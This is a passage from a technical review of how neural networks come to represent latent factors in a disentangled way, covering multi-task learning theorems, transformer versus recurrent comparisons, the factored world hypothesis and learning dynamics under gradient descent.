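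Their first theorem shows when weak alignment implies strong alignment. Suppose two ReLU networks are weakly aligned both before a nonlinearity and at the next layer's input. Each neuron that the task uses puts a kink in that input where the neuron switches on. A linear map can neither create nor remove a kink, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on at the same point. If the task requires at least $m$ such neurons in a layer of $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the axes must match. For a task that needs 100 neurons in a layer of 1,000, the theorem guarantees a match for only 10% of them.

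A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant neurons, their axes almost always match in earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks have few enough redundant neurons for the theorem to apply, and whether training tends to avoid the exceptional cases. Wide networks usually have many more neurons than their task needs, which may be why Brown and colleagues found so little agreement between them.

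In transformers, the result applies to the hidden neurons of the feedforward blocks and, in a modified form, to attention heads. It does not apply to the residual stream, so it cannot directly explain the weak preference that de Varda and colleagues measured there. They suggest that some of the stream's axes may come from feedforward neurons that write strongly to particular coordinates.

In this account, the kinks come from the nonlinearity, and a linear network solving the same task would still have arbitrary axes. The task determines how many neurons the network must use and where they switch on. Matching axes do not imply disentangled factors, because two networks could agree on every neuron even if each neuron mixed colour with position.

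## Do many simultaneous tasks force disentanglement, and are transformers better at it than recurrent networks?

A network trained on many tasks that depend on the same latent factors can solve all of them from one good estimate of those factors. Such training might therefore lead any architecture to a disentangled representation, as long as the network learns the tasks. Architecture would then mainly affect how many tasks this takes and which grade of disentanglement results.

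### Many tasks in feedforward networks

Johnston and Fusi tested this idea with five latent factors. They first trained a separate network to scramble the factors, spreading them over as many dimensions as possible without losing information. The scrambled code had a dimensionality of about 190, and only about 4% of its neurons responded to any one input. Decoders fitted on half of the factor space did much worse on the other half.

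A feedforward network then learned a set of yes-or-no tasks from this code. The answer to each task depended on which side of a random flat boundary in the factor space the input lay. With one task, the activity in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a single dimension that carried the answer. With eight tasks, a linear classifier trained on half of the factor space was more than 90% correct on the other half. With nine, a linear regression generalised with an $r^2$ above 0.8, even though the training labels gave only the side of each boundary, not the distance from it. Changing the network's width or depth made little difference. Reinforcement learning, in which the network received rewards instead of correct answers, gave similar results with about ten tasks.

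Johnston and Fusi explain this by the pattern in the tasks' answers. A linear map produces the answers from the last hidden layer, so training strengthens whatever activity there matches that pattern. The answers to $P$ unrelated tasks would vary in $P$ dimensions, but when the task boundaries are flat, the answers are correlated and vary in only about $\min(P, D)$ dimensions, where $D$ is the number of factors. With 15 tasks and five factors, a roughly five-dimensional copy of the factors therefore dominates the layer.

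If this explanation is right, a network trained on tasks without this shared structure shouldn't recover the factors. To create such tasks, Johnston and Fusi divided the factor space into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. The answers to different grid tasks were almost uncorrelated, and the network didn't recover the factors. When it also learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries, however, its representation stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks, so the relation between the tasks matters more than their number.

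Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an exact formula for a simpler case, a linear network with two binary factors. Suppose that the disc is either blue or red and either on the left or on the right. The inputs vary partly with the colour itself and partly with the combination of colour and position. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the variation with the combination divided by the strength of the variation with colour, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the target outputs. At the end of training, the parallelism score for colour is

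$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

If the network has to report colour and position separately, the targets don't depend on their combination, so $\nu_y=0$ and the score is 1, however tangled the inputs are. If $\nu_x=1$, the colour steps on the left and on the right are perpendicular in the input. The score is then 0.67 when $\nu_y=0.04$ and 0 when $\nu_y=1$. Grid tasks resemble this last case because many of their answers depend on combinations.

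The formula assumes symmetric data and a final layer that is always optimal. Yang and colleagues also trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of 3D shapes. The network's score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. In their extension to nonlinear networks, ReLU makes the result depend less on the targets and more on the inputs, which agrees with Alleman and colleagues' comparison of ReLU and Tanh.

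### Noisy observations of a hidden point

Vafidis and colleagues extended the approach to networks that gather evidence over time. In each trial, they draw a hidden point $x^*$ with $D$ factors, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At every step the network receives $f(X(t))$, where

$$X(t)=x^*+\sigma\,\varepsilon(t).$$

Here $\varepsilon(t)$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each factor, and $f$ is a fixed, randomly initialised network that mixes the factors nonlinearly into 40 numbers. Task $i$ is to decide whether $c_i\cdot x^*>b_i$, where the unit vector $c_i$ is perpendicular to the task's boundary. The network answers all the tasks at the end of the trial. For each task, an optimal network outputs the probability that $c_i\cdot x^*>b_i$ given all its observations.

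The theorem applies to any network with optimal outputs. It assumes that there is some noise, that $f$ never maps two points to the same observation, and that the vectors $c_i$ span the factor space, which requires at least $D$ tasks. The network's state then determines the best estimate of $x^*$. If the output function is a sigmoid or close to one, the estimate is approximately linear in the state. As the number of randomly placed boundaries grows far beyond $D$, the estimate's decoders also become orthogonal.

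### From probabilities to distances

The proof works backwards from the output probabilities. Because $f$ loses no information, an optimal network can do as well as one that receives $X(1),\dots,X(t)$ directly. Without prior knowledge of $x^*$, its distribution given these observations is a Gaussian centred on their average $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt t$ in every direction.

Only the direction perpendicular to a boundary matters for the corresponding task. The signed distance from the boundary to $\mu$ is $k_i=c_i\cdot\mu-b_i$, so the probability that $x^*$ lies on the "yes" side is

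$$\hat Y_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution. Since $\Phi$ always increases, the distance follows from the output:

$$k_i=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y_i).$$

An output of 0.5 means that $\mu$ lies on the boundary, and a more confident output means that it lies further away. Each distance confines $\mu$ to a line parallel to the boundary, or to a flat surface when there are more than two factors. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the vectors $c_i$, all these conditions together read $C\mu=k+b$, which has the solution

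$$\mu=(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top(k+b).$$

A phone can work out its position from its distances to several masts in much the same way.

For example, suppose the two boundaries are $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$, the noise is $\sigma=0.2$, and there are four observations, so that $\sigma/\sqrt t=0.1$. Suppose also that the network outputs 0.841 for the first task and 0.023 for the second. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.841)\approx1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.023)\approx-2$, the signed distances to the boundaries are 0.1 and −0.2. The boundaries are the coordinate axes, so these distances are the coordinates of the estimate, $\mu=(0.1,\,-0.2)$.

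With the first task alone, every point with $x_1=0.1$ would fit, and the network could discard the second factor, so the theorem needs at least as many tasks as factors. A third task with the boundary $x_1+x_2=0$ would add nothing for an optimal network, because the first two tasks would already fix its output at 0.24. Extra tasks help an imperfect network. If its errors on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ tasks.

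The proof requires noise because without it the optimal outputs are always 0 or 1. These outputs show which side of each boundary an input is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Networks can still learn the factors without such noise, as Johnston and Fusi's did. But in the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues, more noise during training made linear probes generalise better to unseen combinations, and with extra noise, three tasks worked as well as twelve.

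### Where the guarantee stops

A state that stored every observation would also determine $\mu$, so the first part of the theorem is weak on its own. Linear decodability comes from the form of the output stage. Each output is the sigmoid of a number $z_i$, which is close to $\Phi(0.59z_i)$, so the distance to boundary $i$ is roughly $0.59\,z_i\,\sigma/\sqrt t$. Since $z_i$ is a linear function of the hidden activations, $\mu$ is approximately linear in them. In the worked example, this approximation gives $(0.098,\,-0.221)$ instead of $(0.1,\,-0.2)$.

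The shortcut works well only near the boundaries. The two curves differ by less than 0.004 on average for $z$ between −10 and 10, but far from a boundary a tiny difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in distance. With four observations, a point 0.5 from a boundary should produce an output of 0.9999997, from which the linear formula gives a distance of 0.89 instead of 0.5. The proof also allows $x^*$ to be anywhere, whereas the experiments confine it to a square or cube, which changes the optimal outputs near the edges. The accuracy of linear probes in the trained networks therefore does not follow from the theorem alone.

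Orthogonality has a weaker guarantee. In the theorem, the state consists of the numbers $z_i$ themselves, one for each task. The decoders are then the rows of $A=(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$, and because

$$AA^\top=(C^\top C)^{-1},$$

they are orthogonal exactly when $C^\top C$ is diagonal. Two perpendicular boundaries meet this condition, while two boundaries 60 degrees apart give decoders 117 degrees apart. With many random boundaries, the unevenness averages out and $C^\top C$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix.

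In the networks that Vafidis and colleagues trained, however, a learned matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ lies between the hidden layer and the sigmoids. The hidden layer's decoders are then the rows of $AW_{\text{out}}$, so their angles depend on what the network has learned as well as on the tasks. A network could skew its hidden code and compensate in $W_{\text{out}}$ without changing any output. The theorem therefore guarantees the first grade of disentanglement in the hidden layer, at least approximately, but not the second. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) gives one reason to expect the second grade as well, showing analytically that the optimal code for many tasks with shared latent variables places those variables in orthogonal subspaces. But training may not find the optimal code, and architecture could affect how close a network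 comes to it.

### What the recurrent networks learned

Vafidis and colleagues trained leaky recurrent networks with 64 neurons on trials of 20 observations, with $\sigma=0.2$. With two factors, linear probes reached a median $r^2$ of 0.96 on the quadrant held out from fitting, and 0.97 when fitted on all quadrants. Both values are close to the noise limit.

Activity in these networks moved over a two-dimensional sheet of stable states as evidence arrived. Each point on the sheet stored one estimate of the two factors, and the estimate drifted only slightly after the observations stopped. Networks trained without noise did not form such a sheet.

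The result also held under conditions that the main theorem doesn't cover. With 24 tasks, doubling the noise in one factor left the median $r^2$ at 0.96, and asymmetric noise lowered it only to 0.95. Correlations of up to 0.97 between the factors had little effect, but performance dropped sharply when the factors were perfectly correlated and so could no longer be told apart in the training data. Adding tasks with curved boundaries, which depended on the product of the two factors, gave a median $r^2$ of 0.94.

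The networks did not reach the third grade of disentanglement because their neurons mixed the factors. Nothing in the training favoured single-factor neurons, since the boundaries cut across the factors at many angles and there was no activity penalty like the one Whittington and colleagues used. Only about 10% of the recurrent networks' neurons were active at any time, whereas the transformers' activity was not sparse.

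The benefit also depended on how the network received its tasks. Vafidis and colleagues trained another recurrent network on two tasks, one at a time, with an extra input that identified the current task. One task asked which of two streams of evidence was stronger, and the other asked whether their sum was positive. The two tasks' decision boundaries together span the factor space, but the network tracked the difference in one region of its state space and the sum in another, and neither region contained both factors.

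Johnston and Fusi tried a milder change, giving the answer to only one task with each training example. Their network then needed 11 tasks to pass the classification threshold and 14 to pass the regression threshold, up from 8 and 9. Receiving answers one at a time therefore doesn't necessarily prevent disentanglement. A cue may be more harmful because it lets the network compute only what the current task needs, although the two experiments also differ in architecture and number of tasks.

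### Are transformers "particularly suited"?

Vafidis and colleagues conclude that transformers are "particularly suited" to disentangling. In recurrent networks, the angles between the decoders approached 90 degrees only when there were many more tasks than factors. In transformers, they were close to 90 degrees once there were as many tasks as factors. Transformers also generalised almost perfectly from that point on, including with more than two factors, whereas recurrent networks often needed more tasks.

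With many tasks, LSTMs instead had the highest scores on unseen combinations. Vafidis and colleagues expect recurrent models to do better in the long run because the task consists of accumulating evidence. Among the recurrent designs, plain networks beat leaky ones when there were few tasks. The evidence thus favours transformers for needing fewer tasks and LSTMs for final accuracy.

Part of the transformers' advantage with two factors is less surprising because Vafidis and colleagues apparently spread the boundaries evenly over all orientations in that experiment. With even spacing, $C^\top C$ is diagonal for two or more tasks, so the formula already gives right angles for the numbers passed to the sigmoids. With more factors, they placed the boundaries at random, and the transformers still reached nearly right angles earlier than the theorem guarantees, which is the better evidence for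 a difference between architectures.

The networks shared most training settings, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of attention. The weight counts in the table are estimates for standard versions of each design and exclude the final readout.

| | Leaky recurrent network | LSTM | GPT-2-style transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Training batches | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
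| Trainable weights (estimate) | 7,000 | 27,000 | 53,000 |
| Last operation on each measured activation | ReLU | Tanh multiplied by a gate | No ReLU or Tanh |

The transformers were trained on a fifth as many batches, which makes their performance with few tasks more impressive. But at the same width, a standard transformer layer with its feedforward block has more than seven times as many weights as the leaky network, and an extra nonlinear step for unscrambling the observations. Longer training might also have increased or decreased the angles in the transformers.

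Differences in the activation function could matter as much as attention does. The probes read the recurrent network's activity after a ReLU, and Alleman and colleagues found that ReLU produces less parallel codes than Tanh. Yang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, the outputs of both ReLU and an S-shaped function are less parallel than their inputs. They found signs of the same effect in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing nonlinearities helped linear probes generalise. The transformer's final vector comes from the residual stream, which has no ReLU of its own. A fairer test would measure the recurrent network before its ReLU, or give both designs the same activation function at the point of measurement.

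The task also suits attention, because the optimal estimate is an average of the observations and an attention head computes weighted averages. A recurrent network has to build up the average through repeated updates and keep it stable. The order of the observations carried no information, so Vafidis and colleagues left out the transformer's usual positional encoding. The transformer's advantage could be smaller or absent on a task in which order mattered.

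The theorem cannot be used to choose between these explanations because it applies to any system with optimal outputs, regardless of architecture. Its predictions are therefore the same for transformers and recurrent networks that have such outputs. The experiments show that, under these settings, a small transformer trained with correct answers needs fewer tasks than a small recurrent network to reach an orthogonal code. They are much weaker evidence that attention causes this difference, or that large transformers trained without correct answers behave the same way.

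### When the architecture adds axis alignment

Architecture can have a clearer effect on the third grade of disentanglement. *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) builds on the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues but studies factors with separate categories, such as three colours and three shapes. The network has one group of neurons for each factor just before the output. Only the neuron with the largest input in each group becomes active, with an activity of 1.

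If the network gives the correct probabilities for enough varied tasks, the categories are again a linear function of the activity. But here, every activity pattern has exactly one active neuron in each group. Gutheil and colleagues prove that a linear map between two complete sets of such patterns can only reorder the groups and the neurons within each group, so each neuron stands for one category of one factor. With ordinary neurons, the same tasks would allow any invertible linear mixture of the categories.

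The proof assumes that the groups match the factors in number and size and that training succeeds. Training did not always succeed. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, the network solved the tasks perfectly in three of five runs. Choosing a single winner also gives no useful gradient, so Gutheil and colleagues had to approximate one and add noise during training.

Another experiment replaced the strict competition with softmax, which divides the activity among the neurons instead of choosing one. The activity then spread over several neurons, and the categories did not separate. Attention uses softmax to compute its weights, so this result gives little reason to expect axis-aligned factors from a standard transformer. It also shows that tasks and architecture can contribute separately, since the tasks made the factors linearly decodable and the strict competition removed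 the remaining freedom to mix them.

### Different tasks over the same world

If tasks influence representations this strongly, the same architecture should develop different representations when the tasks change. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in small transformers that predicted text one character at a time. The hidden factors were the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The training data contained no coordinates, only arbitrary identification numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three.

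Park defined seven tasks and first trained a separate transformer on each. The transformer trained only to decide whether two line segments cross failed to learn the task. For the other six tasks, linear probes recovered the coordinates well, but the arrangement of the cities differed. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, angles produced a curved or flat sheet, and compass directions produced separate clusters. The same architecture could therefore produce very different geometries that still allowed linear decoding.

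Training transformers on two tasks instead of one made their representations more alike. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares whether the same pairs of cities are close together in two networks. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotating the representations. Alignment was as low as 0.48 between transformers trained on different single tasks, but always exceeded 0.84 between those trained on different pairs of tasks. It averaged about 0.85 even when the pairs had no task in common. Every transformer saw the same total number of examples, so more training does not explain the difference. The crossing task also became learnable when Park paired it with any other task.

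A transformer trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities so that their main directions of variation showed a recognisable world map, even though each example contained only one task and began with its name. The recurrent network of Vafidis and colleagues failed to keep both factors under a similar arrangement. The tasks may explain the difference, because most of Park's questions need both coordinates of each city, whereas the recurrent network could answer each of its questions from a single sum or difference. Because the architectures also differ, the comparison does not show that transformers are better at sharing a representation between named tasks.

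The alignment scores do not test whether the two coordinates are orthogonal. Park therefore provides evidence that tasks shape the geometry of representations and that several tasks together narrow the range of possible geometries, but not that the resulting representations reach the second grade of disentanglement.

The network did not always use its shared representation for new information. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and continued training the seven-task transformer on questions about them. Training on angles let the transformer answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but training on distances let it answer only distance questions. Training on distances and a second task together often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone.

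Linear probes fitted on the original cities showed where the model represented the invented cities added later. When the additional training included the distance task, the errors in the invented cities' coordinates were nearly ten times as large as when it did not. A transformer trained with the invented cities from the start placed them correctly, so their location did not cause the errors. Doubling the transformer's width did not remove the effect. Distance also produced the least typical geometry when Park trained models on single tasks. Because only one task had this effect and only one architecture was tested, it is unclear whether the cause is the task itself or how a transformer learns it.

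## Do transformers trained on prediction represent independent factors separately?

Vafidis and colleagues trained their networks on correct answers to questions about the latent factors. A language model learns only to predict the next token, and its training data doesn't identify the factors. Shai and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that small transformers trained on next-token prediction still represent independent factors in nearly orthogonal subspaces. They attribute this to an inductive bias of the architecture, but the output layer and the optimiser could produce much of the same result in other networks.

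### Hidden generators and predictive vectors

Shai and colleagues generate their training sequences mostly with hidden Markov models. At each step, a hidden Markov model moves to a new hidden state and emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each symbol $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ lists the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one state (the row) to another (the column).

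An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the symbols can keep a row vector $\eta$ with the probability of each hidden state. After the symbol $x$, the new vector is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues call $\eta$ the predictive vector, because two contexts with the same vector have the same probabilities for everything that follows.

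One of their processes, Mess3, has three states and emits the symbols 0, 1 and 2. With the settings of the main experiment, its matrix for the symbol 0 is

$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.42&0.03&0.03\\0.09&0.14&0.03\\0.09&0.03&0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all three states start equally likely, one 0 changes the predictive vector to $(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2)$ and a second 0 to about $(0.73,\ 0.13,\ 0.13)$. The three entries always sum to one, so the vector varies in only two dimensions and corresponds to a point in a triangle. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a 2024 precursor to the study, reported that transformers represent such vectors geometrically. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the transformers in that work encoded them linearly in their final activations, though less strongly at some points midway through training.

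The other process, the Bloch Walk, models repeated measurements of a small quantum system and emits four symbols. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce it, but the same update rule works with more general matrices. Its predictive vector also has three entries and varies in two dimensions, because one entry is fixed.

### Why five factors need 242 dimensions or only 10

Suppose that five three-state processes run side by side. A joint representation tracks the probability of every combination of states. There are $3^5=243$ combinations, and their probabilities sum to one, which leaves 242 dimensions. A factored representation tracks the five predictive vectors separately and needs only $5\times(3-1)=10$. In general, if factor $n$ has a predictive vector with $d_n$ entries, the two counts are

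$$\prod_n d_n-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_n(d_n-1).$$

The extra dimensions come from multiplying the factors' probabilities. Suppose two independent binary factors are in state 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their joint probabilities are $(1-p)(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$, $p(1-q)$ and $pq$. All four follow from $p$ and $q$, so two numbers are enough to represent them without losing information. But $pq$ is not a linear function of $p$ and $q$, so a network that stores the four joint probabilities needs a third dimension. With five three-state factors, the possible product distributions form a curved 10-dimensional surface that spans 242 dimensions.

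The smaller code stays lossless as long as new tokens do not tie the factors together. Shai and colleagues express this condition, conditional independence, as

$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\dots\otimes T_N^{(x)},$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. If the joint vector is a product $\eta_1\otimes\dots\otimes\eta_N$ before the update, each factor's matrix acts only on that factor's vector, and the result is again a product. Factors may still influence one another if the influence passes through the tokens. For instance, the symbol that one process has just emitted could decide how the next process moves.

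When factors are correlated, a factored representation leaves out the correlations and so predicts less accurately. Shai and colleagues' "factored world hypothesis" is that transformers have an inductive bias towards representing factors in separate, orthogonal subspaces even when this makes their predictions worse.

### Five factors behind one token

The main experiment combines three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walks. At each step, each process emits one symbol, which gives $3\times3\times3\times4\times4=432$ possible combinations. Each combination gets its own integer, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. The transformer receives only these integers, so it can find the factors only by learning from the order of the tokens which ones share a symbol from the same process.

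Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream on sequences of eight tokens. They used the Adam optimiser without weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed the weights towards a simple solution. They took most of their measurements after the last layer.

Before training, it took about 100 principal components to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. This number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed about 135. When the researchers varied one factor at a time, the counts for the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the varied data combined. The Bloch Walks used four components each, which leaves two for each Mess3 process. For all ten pairs of factors, the overlap between their two leading directions dropped sharply during training. The factors therefore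 came close to the orthogonal grade of disentanglement but did not quite reach it.

A 120-dimensional model could not have held the full joint representation, so this result alone does not show a bias toward the smaller one. Transformers with up to 480 dimensions provide better evidence, because they had ample room for the joint representation and still used a low-dimensional one. Results were similar for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

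The factors were already separate in the token embedding, the table that turns each integer into a vector before the first layer. After training, the table had only about 12 non-negligible singular values, and successive pairs of principal components separated the tokens by the hidden symbols they encoded. The untrained table had no such structure.

In another experiment, the factors formed a chain in which earlier symbols changed the behaviour of later processes. This made the factors correlated, but they still met the condition for a lossless factored code. The number of dimensions again fell to 10.

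Linear regression recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors, but such regressions can be misleading. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) examined a transformer trained on a single Mess3 process. Ordinary regression decoded the predictive vector almost perfectly, yet moving the activations along the directions it found hardly changed the output. The regression had put over 90% of its weight on one direction in which the activations had almost no variance. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded less accurately, but moving the activations along its directions changed the predictions largely as it should.

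Shai and colleagues discard the weakest directions in their regressions, choosing the cut-off by accuracy on held-out data. This may not prevent misleading results, because in Emneby and colleagues' Mess3 test the misleading regression also did better on held-out data. The dimension counts are safer because they depend on the directions with the most variance. None of these measurements involves changing the activations, so they do not show that later computation uses the arrangement.

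### Noise that ties the factors together

To test whether transformers prefer a factored representation, Shai and colleagues made that representation lossy. They used a noisy channel that replaced each token, with probability $\varepsilon$, with a random other one. The observer does not know which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the two factors become correlated. If later tokens confirm what one token suggested about the first factor, that token was probably genuine, and what it suggested about the second factor deserves more trust too. A product of separate probabilities cannot express these correlated beliefs exactly.

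The noise levels ranged from 0.001 to 0.5. At every level, the number of dimensions fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps, before any expansion. Up to $\varepsilon=0.05$, the variance was spread almost as it was without noise. From 0.1 upwards, the transformers used more and more dimensions. Even at the highest levels, the final spread was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

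Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers learn the factored solution quickly, keep it even though it reduces accuracy, and abandon it only under sustained pressure from the training loss. But the evidence from the noisy runs consists mainly of dimension counts, and a network can use ten dimensions without using the ten in the factored solution. In the run without noise, the count fell below ten before the factored arrangement appeared, so a low count early in training can also mean that the network has not learned much yet. Measuring the overlap between factor subspaces at the early minimum would distinguish the two cases.

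The early representation predicts less accurately than the best possible one, but the network had not yet learned a better one to use instead.

### Recurrent networks and the softmax output

Factoring does not seem to require the transformer architecture, since recurrent networks also do it. Shai and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on the five independent factors, and linear maps recovered every factor from all of them. A recurrent network with 32 dimensions needed about 10 components to explain 95% of the variance, much like the transformers. One with 64 dimensions needed about 16, and an LSTM with 32 dimensions behaved similarly. A recurrent network with 256 dimensions had enough for the joint representation but was still much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

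Recurrent networks thus also tend to represent independent factors separately, but less strongly than transformers, and less cleanly as they grow wider. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the architecture or from how training proceeds. A simpler possible explanation, which they do not test, is the activation function, as in the comparison by Vafidis and colleagues. Recurrent networks usually apply a squashing function to their state, which can bend a flat arrangement of points into extra dimensions.

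Something that all these networks have in common may explain why they factor. The following argument is not from the study. The last step of each network is a linear map that gives every token $x$ a score $\ell_x$, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{\ell_x}}{\sum_y e^{\ell_y}}.$$

A transformer predicts the true token probabilities only if its logits equal the logarithms of those probabilities, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The probabilities of independent factors multiply, so their logarithms add up in the logits.

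Take two binary factors, where the first emits a 1 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The observed tokens are the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The correct logits for the four tokens are then

$$(0,\ v,\ u,\ u+v)=u\,(0,0,1,1)+v\,(0,1,0,1).$$

For $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$ this gives the following values.

| Token | Probability | Logit |
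|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 01 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 1.79 |

As $p$ and $q$ change, the probabilities vary in three dimensions but the logits vary in only two, one for each factor. The vector that enters the final linear map therefore needs only two dimensions. This holds for any network that ends in a linear map and a softmax, including transformers, recurrent networks and feedforward networks. A network that stored the joint probabilities instead would need an extra nonlinear step to take their logarithms.

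By the same reasoning, a factor with $k$ symbols in the main experiment adds at most $k-1$ dimensions to the logits, so three factors with three symbols and two with four need at most $3\times2+2\times3=12$, compared with 10 under the factored world hypothesis. The difference comes from the two four-symbol factors, the Bloch Walks. Their predictive vectors vary in two dimensions, but the logarithms of their symbol probabilities also vary in a third, less than a quarter as far as in the other two. The measured values of 11 and 12 are compatible with either account.

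The argument also applies to the token embedding. After a single token, the correct logits for the next token are a sum of five contributions, one from each hidden symbol. An embedding that sums one vector per symbol is enough to produce these logits, and it again needs 12 dimensions. Shai and colleagues also give 12 for the embedding, but they derive it from the number of symbols rather than from the softmax.

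Linear regression recovers the predictive vectors well, even though the activations only have to supply logarithms of probabilities, because the logarithm is almost linear over the range of probabilities involved. In the Mess3 processes of the main experiment, the probability of a given next symbol always lies between 0.26 and 0.48.

The softmax constrains only the last vector, so earlier layers could still hold a joint representation that the network reduces at the end. It also does not guarantee orthogonality in the residual stream. Once the shared constant is removed, the two logit directions in the example are perpendicular, but the final linear map could produce them from skewed directions. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee orthogonality either.

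The study's design makes the softmax especially influential. In these generators, each factor's predictive vector corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of its next symbol, so the output always depends on every factor in full. Factors that matter only for later tokens would be a harder test. One could also train the same transformer to output the probabilities directly, with a squared-error loss and no softmax. Its last layer would then have to represent products such as $pq$, so factored codes in its earlier layers would be much better evidence of an architectural bias.

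### Learning few dimensions first

The softmax argument covers independent factors, but it doesn't explain why the transformers in the noisy runs started with few dimensions when the exact solution needed more. Extending the example suggests a reason. Suppose the channel replaces 20% of the tokens with one of the other three. The correct logits are then no longer an exact sum, and they need a third direction. Leaving this direction out raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats per prediction (the nat is the usual unit of training loss), while ignoring both factors raises it by about 0.11 nats, over 300 times as much. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss fastest, so it would tend to learn the factors first and their correlation later, even without a preference for factored representations.

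*Position* (2026) raises a similar doubt about simplicity biases in general. Networks may first learn patterns that occur disproportionately often in the data, and seem to learn simple patterns first only because those frequent patterns happen to be simple.

Theory also suggests that gradient descent begins with few dimensions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) analyses networks that start from very small weights. In a linear network with two layers of weights, component $k$ of the solution at first grows like $e^{s_kt}$, where $s_k$ measures how strongly that component links the inputs to the outputs, so small differences in $s_k$ become large differences in size. If the weights start at 0.001 and the strongest component is twice as strong as the next, the second has reached only about $0.001^{1/2}\approx0.03$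 when the first reaches 1. The loss then stays on a plateau until the next component has grown.

Zhang and colleagues find that other architectures also gain complexity in stages. ReLU networks add kinks, convolutional networks add kernels, and attention models add heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that the best direction for a deep ReLU network to leave the initial plateau makes its deeper layers' weight matrices close to rank one. If such stages produce the early factoring, then the factoring comes from a property of gradient descent that many architectures share.

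Gradient descent could contribute to orthogonality. In a linear network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, very small steps keep $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ constant. If the weights start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, so the components (the singular vectors) of the learned map occupy perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. The logit directions of independent factors are also perpendicular, so gradient descent would favour the arrangement that Shai and colleagues observed. It is uncertain whether this carries over from linear networks to transformers.

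Real training differs from the theory, which assumes very small steps and small starting weights and has its most detailed results for two-layer networks. Shai and colleagues also used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The closest evidence from language is in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024). The transformers in that study first learned interactions among small numbers of tokens, then stopped improving on these while they continued to learn interactions among larger numbers. This resembles learning factors before correlations, but it concerns visible tokens instead of hidden factors.

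Training transformers with the optimiser Muon on the noisy data could help show whether the factored stage comes from the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent in deep linear networks with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of Muon. Ordinary gradient descent learns the components one after another, while the spectral version learns them all at the same speed from the start. The optimiser would be the likelier cause if the factored stage disappeared under Muon, and the architecture or the data would be likelier if it remained.

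### Filling in masked tokens

Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict each token from the ones before it. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, instead trained transformers to fill in hidden tokens using all the visible ones. Each input was a square board, 8 or 10 tokens wide, with one or more objects on a uniform background. An object was a fixed arrangement of tokens, and the same token could occur in several objects. Knowing which object a hidden token belongs to and its position in that object is enough to fill it in.

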